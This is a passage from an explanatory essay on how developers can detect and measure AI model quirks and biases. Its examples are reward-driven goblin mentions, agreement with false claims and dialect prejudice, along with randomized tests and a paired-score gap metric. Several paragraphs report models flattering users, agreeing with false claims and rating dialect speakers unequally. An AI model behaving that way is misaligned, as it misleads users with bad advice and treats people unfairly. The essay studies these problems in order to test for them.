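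Both cases suggest that quirks and biases differ in kind, even when the same training produces them. Juzek and Ward's argument, which they apply only to words, fits this distinction. It makes sense to ask whose preferences should count when the issue is "delve", because no wording is right for every reader. The question makes little sense for dialect prejudice, because rejecting speakers of African American English would be unfair even if raters looked down on the dialect.

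Because quirks and biases have shared causes, a developer who discovers that a reward favours goblins or bold text should check what else it favours, including things no user has complained about.

### Other criteria and how to test them

A developer could instead ask whether a behaviour affects people's decisions, treats people unequally or departs from the developer's stated intent. The table shows which problems each criterion would probably identify.

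| Criterion | Goblins | Agreement with false claims | Dialect prejudice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annoyance | Yes | Only if users notice and mind | Rarely |
| Effect on decisions | Probably not | Yes | Yes, if people act on the judgement |
| Unequal treatment | No | Not if the model agrees with everyone | Yes |
| Departure from stated intent | Yes, if the intent is specific enough | Yes, if the developer tests for it | Yes, if the developer tests for it |

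To measure how a habit affects decisions, a developer would randomly give people one of two answers that differ only in that habit, then compare what they do. To test the habit of mentioning goblins, half of the participants might receive oven repair instructions that call the fault a goblin, and the other half the same instructions in plain words. The developer would then count how many people in each group repaired the oven.

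Such experiments are expensive because detecting small effects takes many participants. Detecting an increase in successful repairs from 50% to 52% would take about 9,800 participants in each group, according to the sample-size formula for comparing two versions of a model. The developer also needs to know which decision is better. That is easy to judge when someone is repairing an oven, but harder when friends are quarrelling, because a change in behaviour there isn't necessarily for the worse.

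A test for unequal treatment uses matched inputs, like the paired tweets. Kondapally and colleagues measure the average size of the difference between the model's scores for the two versions:

gap = (1/N) · Σ |score(standard version) − score(dialect version)|

Here N is the number of pairs, and the sum runs over all of them. If a model rates the standard version one point higher in one pair and one point lower in another, the ordinary average difference is zero, but the gap is one point. The gap therefore captures effects of dialect that cancel out in the average. It doesn't show which dialect the model favours, and random variation in the ratings can also produce a gap, so a developer needs a baseline, such as Abdullah and Orji's comparison between people who like red and people who like blue.

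Developers who detect unequal treatment can't always fix it. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama to give each dialect tweet the score it had given the standard version. When the model rated tweets separately, the training reduced the standardized difference between the two versions' scores for six of the 12 traits. When it rated them side by side, the difference shrank for only four traits and grew for the other eight.

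A developer would need to test separately for equal treatment and for agreement with false claims. When the models in the *ELEPHANT* study sided with both parties to a conflict, they treated the two people alike but gave at least one of them bad advice.

To test for departures from stated intent, a developer has to write down what it wants and check both the model's answers and the rewards that shaped them. OpenAI did part of this when it compared how the Nerdy reward scored answers with and without creature words. A check like this can find a problem before users complain and doesn't require proof of harm.

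Comparing a model's behavior with its developer's intent can miss defects when the intent itself is flawed or incomplete. A developer that wants its model to please users will find nothing wrong with flattery, and one that never considers dialect has no reason to compare the model's responses to tweets in different dialects. Vague intentions are also hard to test, since a request for playful language doesn't establish how often the model should mention goblins.
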